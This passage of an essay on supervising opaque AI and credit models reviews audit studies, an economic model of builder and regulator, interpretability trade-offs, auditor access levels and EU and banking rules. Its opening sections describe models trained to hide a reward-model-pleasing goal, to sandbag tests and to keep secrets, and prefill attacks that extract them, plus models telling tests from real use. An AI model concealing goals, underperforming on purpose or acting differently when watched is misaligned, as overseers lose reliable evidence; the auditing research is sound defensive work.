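In Rotterdam and in the DeepSeek tests, nobody knew beforehand what there was to find, so how much the outsiders missed is unknown. Researchers can measure this by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is, as Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

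The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have an unwanted goal. Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents in which reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained the chatbot on these documents. They then trained it to act on many of the preferences. It also began to act on others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

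Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for supervisors because it shows that outsiders with enough access can discover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It is much weaker evidence about the weights, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the preferences in plain English. A team that noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the data for chocolate and find the explanation. Each team had either both the weights and the data or neither, so the comparison can't separate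 their effects.

Four teams is also a small sample. If one team had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less experience, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. All the teams also knew they were looking for a planted problem, while a supervisor usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Marks and colleagues then tried eight techniques individually, this time knowing the answer. One simple technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to keep its preferences secret when replying as the assistant, but it could reveal them when writing as the user. Many chat services don't let customers do this, but anyone with the weights can give the model any text, so access to the weights helped here even though nobody had to examine them.

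### Looking inside or asking more questions

Later trials compared techniques that look inside a model with techniques that only use its text input and output. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, including one kind that would give hints about a word but never say it. They then measured how much each technique helped an investigator guess the secret. In at least two of their three settings, the best technique was a *prefill attack*, in which the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which it may do even if it would have refused to start the answer itself. Techniques that examined the model's internal values also revealed secrets, but they were not generally better than prefill attacks.

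*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly opposing AI regulation. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so the researchers can see which tools help it find the behaviour.

The agent did best with tools that used another language model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools that used the suspect model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Several tools that had produced useful evidence when tested alone did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it used them badly or could not tell good evidence from noise. The result therefore depends partly on the agent, and a skilled human team might get more from the same internal tools, as at least one of the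 successful teams in Anthropic's trial seems to have done.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models were much easier to investigate when they had learned the planted behaviour from fictional documents describing it than when they had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues had relied heavily on such documents, which are an unlikely source of real faults, so their teams may have had one of the easier versions of the problem.

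Altering a model can reveal what conversation does not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied models that deliberately do worse than they can on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in this way, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Conversation failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models convincingly. Measurements of internal values were more promising, but not dependable.

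Further training worked better at recovering the hidden ability. The second team restored the underperforming models' full performance by training them on a single correct answer, without having to find the weights responsible. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had hidden ability. The method is therefore good for finding out what a model can do, which is often what a safety regulator wants to know, but it is a poor test for concealment.

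### Reading and experimenting

None of these outsiders got their main result by reading weights or trees directly. When reading helped, they were mostly reading things people had written, such as Rotterdam's source code or the documents in Anthropic's training data. Step 4 of the argument predicts this. But the outsiders still learned a good deal about the models, which counts against taking the argument to mean that disclosure is useless.

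The outsiders could have learned much of this without the weights. Lighthouse Reports could have done its main experiment in Rotterdam through a website that accepted details of any invented person and returned a score, provided the city didn't limit the number of tries. Amsterdam's arrangement came close to this, since the city ran the tests that the journalists designed. A supervisor with only that kind of access depends on the owner to run the right model and report the results honestly. With her own copy, she can run the tests herself, retrain the model, examine its internal values or switch off the software around it.

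Experiments reveal only what somebody thinks to test for, a limit that a full understanding of the model would not have. Testing the model on randomly chosen applicants offers little protection against a builder who has hidden a trigger in it, and cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model no efficient test would find the trigger. Results from a random sample can also mislead even when nobody has hidden anything, because future applicants may not resemble those in the sample. Amsterdam's retrained model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on applications from 2021 and 2022, but the city found new biases when it used the model on applications in 2023.

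## An economic model of builder and supervisor

The journalists and testers in these cases could try one experiment after another. A regulator who writes rules for a whole industry, however, has to decide in advance what every builder must show her, and she may only have time to take in a few numbers about each model. Blattner and colleagues ask what she should require under these limits.

They treat it as a problem of delegation. In economics, a *principal* delegates a decision to an *agent* who can make it better than she can but has somewhat different goals. Models of delegation go back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s, and in the usual version the principal can restrict the agent's choice directly. Here the agent is the builder, who chooses a prediction model too complex for the principal, the supervisor, to understand. She can therefore only restrict a simple explanation of the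 model.

### What the supervisor controls

The game runs as follows.

1. The supervisor announces which simple explanations she will accept.
2. The builder studies the data and learns what predicts the outcome.
3. He picks the model he likes best among all those whose explanation she accepts.

The explanation is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few input variables, the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to the predictions. Blattner and colleagues assume that the builder wants a low *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If he predicts a 0.9 chance of repayment, the squared error is 0.01 for a borrower who repays and 0.81 for one who defaults. To keep the mathematics manageable, they also assume that the supervisor knows everything the builder learns from the data, so only the model is hidden from her.

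Their Proposition 1 gives the result:

chosen model = explanation the supervisor demands + (builder's ideal model − its own explanation)

The supervisor decides the part of the model that the explanation shows, and the builder chooses the rest exactly as he would have without her. This is because a linear regression leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the variables it used, so the builder's error splits into two sums. One depends only on the weights she fixed, and the other only on the remainder. Her demands therefore can't affect which remainder minimizes the second sum.

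Their example has two yes-or-no variables. Suppose a company lets a hiring manager score job applicants. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has a degree, which half of them do, and let x2 be 1 if there is a gap in the applicant's employment history, which is true of 30%. The two are independent, and the score is

f = θ0 + (x1 − ½) × θ1 + (x2 − 0.3) × θ2

where θ0 is the average score, θ1 the effect of a degree and θ2 the effect of a gap. The company sees an explanation based on degrees alone, so it learns that θ0 = 0.6 and θ1 = 0.2. Both of these models fit that explanation:

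| Applicant | Score if θ2 = 0 | Score if θ2 = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Degree, gap | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| No degree, no gap | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| No degree, gap | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Graduates average 0.70 in both columns and everyone else averages 0.50, so the company can't tell the two models apart, though it might care a great deal which one it has. If half the applicants are women, and 40% of women but only 20% of men have a gap, the second model scores women 0.06 lower than men on average, even if degrees are equally common among them.

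Blattner and colleagues also allow for an interaction by adding (x1 − ½) × (x2 − 0.3) × θ12 to the score. If θ2 = −0.2 and θ12 = 0.6, a gap raises a graduate's score by 0.1 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. The explanation based on degrees still shows 0.2. An explanation based on gaps would show −0.2, which is the average of the two effects, although nobody's score changes by that amount.

### Three policies

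The supervisor could ban complex models and allow only weighted sums of a few variables. She would control the whole model but give up whatever the other variables could have predicted. She could instead allow complex models and demand an explanation. A *general explanation* uses the variables that best summarise the model's predictions overall, as many standard explanation tools are meant to do. A *targeted explanation* uses the variables that best capture where she and the builder disagree.

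In the hiring example, suppose nobody knows before training which variable will matter more. A general explanation would show the effect of degrees, because degrees split applicants evenly and so vary more than gaps, which split them 30 to 70. If the company and the manager disagree only about gaps, a targeted explanation would show the effect of gaps instead.

One can measure how badly each policy serves the company by the average squared distance between the model it gets and the model it wants. Suppose both sides agree about degrees, and consider three possible disagreements:

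| Disagreement | Degree-only model | Complex model, general explanation | Complex model, targeted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager wants θ2 = −0.3, company wants −0.2 | 0.0084 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| Manager wants θ2 = −0.3, company wants −0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Manager wants θ12 = 0.6, company wants 0 (both want θ2 = −0.2) | 0.0084 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |

In the first row, the company mostly agrees with the manager about gaps, so it does better letting him use them than banning them. In the second row, it mostly disagrees with him, and a ban works better for it than the general explanation. The targeted explanation removes the conflict in both rows.

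In the last row, the conflict lies entirely in an interaction between two variables. No explanation based on a single variable can show it, so the company does best to ban complex models. The company could ask for an explanation that includes the product of the two variables, but in a model with hundreds of variables it would have to know which pair to ask about.

Blattner and colleagues prove a general condition (Theorem 1) under which the supervisor should allow complex models. The part of the difference between the builder's ideal model and hers that the explanation fails to capture must be smaller than the part of her ideal model that a simple model fails to capture. A simple model is best when the conflict between builder and supervisor is large or hard to summarise, or when complex models predict only slightly better. A targeted explanation is best when a few variables capture the conflict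 and complex models predict much better. In this theory, a general explanation is never better than a targeted one, though it is just as good if the variables that drive the predictions are also the ones in dispute.

A builder needs no supervision if he and the supervisor differ only in which cases they care about. Suppose this is true of a hospital and the vendor who sells it a diagnostic model. The best prediction for any given patient is the same for both, so a flexible enough model suits each of them. Forcing the vendor to use a simple model would create a conflict, because a simple model has to give up accuracy on some patients to gain it on others, and the vendor would favour his own patients. This relies on the strong assumptions that data is unlimited and that the vendor's patients include every type the hospital sees.

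### The credit test

Blattner and colleagues tried the policies on the records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. They used four fifths of the records for training and the rest for testing. The lender's model uses 518 variables to predict whether a borrower will default within two years. It is made of boosted trees whose outputs are added together, as in Rotterdam's model.

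Their regulator wants accurate scores too, but also a smaller gap between the average scores of white borrowers and those of ethnic and racial minorities. The lender's model doesn't use ethnicity. The researchers inferred it from names and addresses to measure the gap. A simple model here means a weighted sum of five variables, and each explanation also uses five. The lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%.

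| Model | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

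Complex models with an explanation are therefore more accurate than simple ones, and the targeted explanation nearly eliminates the gap in approvals. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a simple model reduces this gap by only 1.0 points, but their detailed results show that the regulator's simple model reduces it by about 3.5 points, from 4.5 to 1.0.

The approval gap is also zero partly because the cut-off happens to be 85%. The gap in average scores is still 4.0 points under the targeted explanation, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model, and scores can affect a loan's terms as well as its approval. The complex model the regulator herself would choose approves minority borrowers 2.3 points *more* often, so she was not aiming for exactly equal approvals.

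The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small, but its size depends on the comparison. The targeted explanation raises the error by about 10%. Predicting the average for every borrower would give an error of about 0.130. The lender's model reduces that by 0.036, and the restriction loses about a quarter of this improvement. A model that used only a commercial credit score would have the same error, 0.1031, as the lender's restricted model with its 518 variables.

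Even a five-number explanation can be hard to read. Two of the variables in the targeted explanation record whether nearly the same credit-card data is missing. When Blattner and colleagues used the explanation variables to predict which group borrowers belong to, these two received weights of about +89 and −89, which almost cancel, as with the bank's two records of one income.

In a second test, the regulator worried instead that the lender would take too much risk before a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently turned down, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none in good times. The regulator cared only about errors in a recession, while the lender gave those errors a weight of 20%. A targeted explanation cut the error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156, but raised it in good times from 0.093 to 0.125. The general explanation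 did almost as well, because the same records of late payment predict both ordinary defaults and defaults in a recession.

The regulator prefers these restricted complex models to any simple one, but the lender does not, although Blattner and colleagues say that both do. With errors weighted as the lender weights them, his restricted complex model scores 0.131, compared with 0.142 for the simple model the regulator would impose and 0.123 for the five-variable model he would choose himself (lower is better). He would therefore accept the explanation rule over the regulator's simple model, but he would rather use his own.

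### What the supervisor has to know

All these results depend on the regulator knowing what she and the lender disagree about. In Amsterdam, an explanation aimed at nationality would not have been designed to reveal the later bias against women.

The general explanation doesn't avoid the problem. Its five variables don't depend on the conflict, but the regulator still has to say what weights she will accept on them. In the credit test, she gets those weights by training her own complex model on the same data, with a penalty for unequal scores, and then summarising it. A regulator who could do that might tell the lender to use her model instead. Blattner and colleagues made her this well informed to separate the effects of complexity and private information, which is reasonable in a theory, but it means their figures show what an unusually capable regulator can achieve with an explanation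 rule.

In the ethnicity case, a regulator with full access to the weights has a better option, provided she knows which group each applicant belongs to. She can run the model, measure the gap in average scores and set a limit on it. She and the lender both want the most accurate model for any given gap, so they disagree only about the size of the gap. Once she fixes that, the lender has an incentive to build the model she would have built. Being restricted to a five-variable summary therefore handicaps her only if something stops her from running the model or getting the data. Trade secrecy could keep her from running the model, and privacy law blocked access to the data in Amsterdam, but the number of weights doesn't prevent her from doing either.

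The theory also assumes a fairly harmless builder. He wants accurate predictions, and any unfairness in the part the supervisor can't see is a side effect. But a manager who wanted to exclude people with employment gaps could choose a much more negative θ2 than accuracy requires, and the explanation based on degrees would look the same.

One safeguard against this is to check outcomes once the model is in use. Blattner and colleagues suggest adding fines for bad outcomes, such as excessive defaults, but they warn that the evidence comes late and that a regulator can't easily distinguish a bad model from bad luck. Lenders who feared such fines might also become too cautious. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a related problem, in which applicants for credit or benefits misreport their circumstances. They give efficient methods for choosing whom to audit,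 even on a limited budget, when the principal can verify individual claims and punish false ones. A supervisor can't verify an individual prediction in this way, because a borrower's default doesn't prove that a predicted 90% chance of repayment was wrong.

The theory has had less scrutiny than its influence on this argument might suggest. Jann Spiess's publication list on RePEc still shows it as a working paper, last revised in May 2024.

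### Whether complexity buys accuracy

Later revisions made a second condition more explicit. In the 2021 draft by Blattner and colleagues, banning complex models was wasteful as long as the conflict of interest was small compared with uncertainty about the world. According to the abstract of the 2024 revision, a ban is wasteful only if complex models also perform sufficiently better than simple ones. If they don't, the supervisor loses almost nothing by requiring a model she can read.

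Rudin thinks this is usually the case when the data are orderly and the variables are meaningful. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A widely reproduced chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, shows one falling smoothly as the other rises, but she points out that it was not based on data.

Her strongest example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included engineers' free-text notes and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by using an interpretable model to find errors in the data, correcting them and retraining. The best predictors they found were small models. If this is typical, a comparison on a fixed dataset underrates interpretable models because it leaves out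 the correction stage, where they help most.

Interpretable models do cost more to build. One method that Rudin describes looks for the set of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard in general, although the program CORELS found the three-rule alternative to COMPAS in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce very small models take significantly longer to train. Someone also has to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful variables.

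Older comparisons favour her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Both complex and interpretable models have improved since then. The most successful interpretable model is probably the explainable boosting machine, the type Amsterdam used. If one had 518 variables and no pairwise terms, an examiner who spent a minute on each curve would finish in under nine hours.

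How much accuracy such a model loses depends on the data. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven. For each model, they also measured how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, then averaged the gap across datasets.

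| Model, tuned and combined | Rating | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated model | 1569 | 6.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, the explainable boosting machine should beat boosted trees on about 29% of datasets, and the linear model should beat them on about 5%. Ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so they can make a small but consistent difference look large. The gaps look milder when measured by error. Very roughly, the explainable boosting machine makes 6% more error than boosted trees, and the linear model 30% more. Even the 6% may understate the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because each entry combines many versions of the same type of model, and a mixture of versions is harder to read than one.

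On some tasks, choosing an interpretable model causes no detectable loss of accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that predict heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable additive model, scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. The best model scored 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The explainable boosting machine also took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the best model took about 19 minutes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes such additive models as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They should do worst where the outcome depends on interactions among many variables, since each of their terms covers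 at most two.

Blattner and colleagues also trained a linear model on all 518 variables. Its error was 0.0959, against 0.0934 for the boosted trees and 0.1103 for the lender's five-variable model. About 85% of the boosted trees' advantage over the lender's model therefore came from using more variables, and only 15% from interactions and curves. In these data, Rudin is right that using a plain form reduces accuracy only a little, and Blattner and colleagues are right that restricting a lender to five variables reduces it a lot, at least if a computer picks the five. Five well-constructed variables might do much better, since a commercial credit score on its own beats the lender's five-variable model.

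This matters for the policy because the supervisor has more options than the test implies. One option between a five-variable model and a large set of decision trees is a weighted sum of 518 variables, which is tedious to work through but has no hidden interactions. She could calculate the gap in average scores directly from the weights by multiplying each one by the difference between the two groups' averages on that variable and adding up the results.

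Very simple models can also be unfair in ways that reading them won't reveal. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models of this kind can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly when they use only a few variables. A supervisor could understand every number in such a model without learning which groups it treats unfairly, because the variable that would distinguish them isn't there. Chang and colleagues also found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another, so the Rashomon effect applies to them too.

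Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule fits well with the economic theory, because the supervisor would learn how much accuracy would be lost by banning complex models, which is half of what she needs to know to choose between the policies. But a lender who prefers complex models has little reason to try hard to build an accurate interpretable one, so the supervisor would want somebody else to check the comparison.

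No simple model can do what a language model does, so banning complex models would ban the whole technology. The mathematics of explanations is also hard to apply to language models, because a prompt is not a row of 518 labelled variables and a regulator can't train her own ideal chatbot to calculate what weights to demand. The advice to begin with the conflict of interest still applies. If she suspects that a company's chatbot flatters people to keep them talking, she will learn more from asking about flattery than from a general account of how the model works.

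## What builders know that the weights do not show, and what supervisors may demand

The regulator in the economic model knows everything the lender learned from the data and lacks only access to the lender's finished model. With open language models, the situation is nearly reversed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but the company has not published the text it trained them on. If neither the builder nor the supervisor can understand the weights, any advantage the builder has must come from something other than the weights.

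### What the builder keeps

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) separate two problems in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries. The first is that researchers, including those who build the models, often cannot trace how a particular input to a general-purpose model leads to a particular output. The second is that builders have an advantage over outsiders because they know which data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They would keep this advantage even if science solved the first problem.

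| What the builder has | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which groups or subjects the model rarely saw, and whether it had seen the test questions before |
| Records of development | Which faults appeared during training, and what the builder did about them |
| Internal test results | Which tests the model failed, including any the builder did not publish |
| Usage logs | What people really ask the model, and where it goes wrong |
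| Staff | Why they chose one version over another, and what worried them |
| Other versions of the model, and the means to train more | Which change in training caused a change in behaviour |

People with access to a model's training data can answer some questions that are very hard to answer from the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Anyone who can inspect the filter and the filtered data has a reason to expect that the model lacks this knowledge. An evaluator with only the weights has to try to elicit it, and if she fails, she may just not have found the right prompt.

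The builder's ability to retrain a model is the hardest advantage for an outsider to match. Suppose a chatbot flatters people, and a supervisor suspects that training on users' ratings caused this. With the weights, she can measure the flattery and perhaps train it away. To test whether the ratings caused it, she would want a second model trained without them. The builder may already have one, or a saved copy from before that stage. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

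Leading companies reportedly have more capable systems internally than the ones they release, and a supervisor who doesn't know about these systems can't ask for their weights.

These advantages don't depend on the number of weights. A bank with a three-variable loan score also has data and records that its regulator lacks. But a regulator who has the scoring rule can work out every decision it will make, so she learns nothing more about its behavior from the bank's test results. With a language model, the builder's test results may be the only evidence of what it does in some situation. High dimensionality makes ordinary business secrets more valuable because outsiders can't get the same information by reading the weights.

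The builder's records cover only what it chose to test, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. A builder who ran only those tests would have had nothing to disclose. A rule that makes builders disclose whatever they find also gives them a reason not to look, so a supervisor would want to specify some of the tests herself.

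### Tools that outsiders cannot run

Builders may also come to understand their models better than outsiders do, because only they can use interpretability tools on the unpublished weights. Anthropic published its diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" but not the model, so outsiders can't check the diagram or draw one for their own prompts. Transluce's results on Llama support the general finding but can't confirm the details for Claude.

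The gap between what builders and supervisors know could widen, because Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out to financial supervisors in *Managing explanations* that reasoning that sounds human does not necessarily show how the model reached its conclusion. If Anthropic's work succeeds, the company will be able to detect things about Claude that a regulator with only the transcript cannot.

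Builders probably have only a modest advantage in understanding their models at present. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only a minority of their diagrams, and in the AuditBench trial, tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less than tools that generated prompts for it. Outsiders can also understand parts of a model better than its builder. Goodfire has studied neurons in a Qwen model that another company trained, and it may well understand them better than that company does.

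### What each kind of access allows

Supervisors who want some of what the builder has must say what they want to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word |
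| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the weights, including further training, but not copy them |
| White-box | Do the same with her own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results |

White-box access does not include anything in the last row, so someone with every weight still can't examine the training data. Access to all the data and documents may also come without the ability to run the model.

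One advantage of having the weights is speed. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a small change in each of 500 input variables would affect one applicant's score. If she can only run the model, she needs 501 runs, one with the original inputs and one for each altered variable. If the model is a neural network and she has the weights, a single backward pass gives her all 500 answers with a few times the computation of one run. A search for inputs that make a model fail may repeat this step thousands of times.

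By early 2024, as far as the public knew, companies had given outside auditors of the leading models little more than black-box access and some documents. Casper and colleagues note that Google, when it lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about language models, because the source code contains nothing that the model learned in training, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights or the training data.

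*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor who queries the system gets evidence about that system, whereas a document may describe something else. She can also repeat her queries easily and compare systems that work in completely different ways. But the paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Casper and colleagues warn that a builder who knows the questions in advance can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

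The two papers disagree about what white-box access includes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defines it to cover the source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues classify all three as outside-the-box access. If a contract promises an auditor "white-box access" without listing what it covers, the two sides could disagree in good faith about what she may see.

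Builders reasonably worry about leaks, because anyone who copied the weight file could run a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors work on the weights remotely without copying them, secure rooms, and legal duties of confidentiality like those in other audited industries. In a secure room, evaluators can work inside the laboratory and leave with only their findings.

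How much evaluators learn depends on what the builder lets them see besides the weights. If they get the weights but no records, they know about as much as someone who has downloaded an open model. If they can read internal test results, follow a model through training and question the staff, they start to share the builder's knowledge. They lose some independence if the company chooses them, pays them or can end the arrangement when it dislikes what they find.

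### When the explanation doesn't match the decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company told the Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. That explanation is easy to understand, but it seems to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. According to the Vienna court, the information CK received, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month.

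The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a firm to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", even when the calculation is complex. The explanation must be both accurate and understandable, so a formula that baffles the customer is not enough, and neither is a simple story that misdescribes the calculation. If the Vienna court establishes that the two assessments differed, Dun & Bradstreet must therefore explain how it reached the unfavourable result.

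CK could hardly check such an explanation by herself. The court's expert wanted her to receive a list of the scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With enough cases, she might have noticed that the rule did not treat similar people the way the firm had told her. But the list would contain other people's data, so it falls under the same procedure as trade secrets. An authority or court reviews the material first and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied customers access whenever a trade secret was involved.

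The customer thus receives an account she can follow, and an authority can inspect the evidence behind it. European data protection law already lets these authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority with the formula and a year of scores could rerun the cases and check whether the claim of "equal weight" was true, even if no official understood the whole model.

The procedure is slow for someone who wants to know why they were refused a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had not explained itself properly, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, in February 2025.

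### Powers to inspect a general-purpose model

Data protection law starts from a decision about one person. The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask a builder for documents and information. If these don't show whether the builder is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate EU-wide risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do so.

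The Commission may request access to a model to evaluate it, either through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though that phrase is presumably broad enough to cover them. A builder could still argue that an interface is enough for a given question. Builders who refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

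These powers give the Commission more of the builder's advantages than a right to the weights alone would. The Commission can ask about training data and internal tests, then run the model to check the answers. The EU's code of practice for builders adds a standard form for documenting a model. What the Commission learns will still depend on whether it knows what to ask for and has people who can use the answers.

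Other laws require less. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which mainly compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which the auditor can calculate without seeing the weights. A 2023 federal executive order required builders of certain large models to share test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that most ways of managing risk from general-purpose AI remain voluntary, although China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection matters here because some of what a builder's staff know is not written down.

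### What bank supervisors ask for

Financial supervisors have dealt with mathematical models for decades, and the builder, the bank and the regulator often know different things about a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on other companies' models. A bank in this position lacks the builder's knowledge and may be unable to answer a supervisor's questions about the model.

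Regulators disagree about what a bank should do when it cannot fully understand a third-party model. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every large language model supplied by another company. It does not cover a model that the bank built itself, even if the bank understands that model no better. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to check a third-party model using the best information available.

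Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but they imply it by expecting directors to understand the models they approve and independent checkers to judge whether the design is sound. They also require closer scrutiny of riskier models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a model nobody can explain tends to count as risky, so the models that are hardest to understand face the strongest demands for understanding.

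Standard explanation tools help only partly. The paper warns that their results can misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or look plausible but be wrong. It suggests that banks use several tools together and justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. It also mentions an option from insurance supervisors, who would let a firm use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. The firm would gain some of the complex model's insight but still make its decisions with a model people can understand.

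Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also consider waivers. A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if it performed clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the outputs stay stable, keep people in charge, and install an automatic cut-off for extreme conditions. In the American credit records, the error of the boosted trees was about 2.6% lower than that of a plain weighted sum of the same variables, and reasonable supervisors could disagree about whether that difference is significant enough to justify a waiver.

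A bank supervisor can limit the harm from a model she doesn't understand by capping how far it can lower the bank's required capital, the bank's own money that absorbs losses. Suppose the standard formula requires £100 million. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank's own models can reduce this by roughly 27.5% at most, to £72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a higher minimum for complex AI models. If it were 90% of the standard requirement, even a disastrously wrong model could lower the bank's required capital by no more than £10 million. Medical diagnoses and chatbot advice have no such simple minimum.

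In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had reviewed. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

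The new guidance does not require anyone to understand a model's internal workings. Examining the theory may be important for some models, but for others a bank may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with alternatives. The bank then compares predictions with actual outcomes, and continues to do so while the model is in use. If a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the Federal Reserve still expects the bank to develop an understanding of the product and monitor its results.

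The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loans. For now, banks have to work out their own controls for language models. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, says the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, an early step towards guidance.

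### Simpler models, wider access or evidence about behaviour

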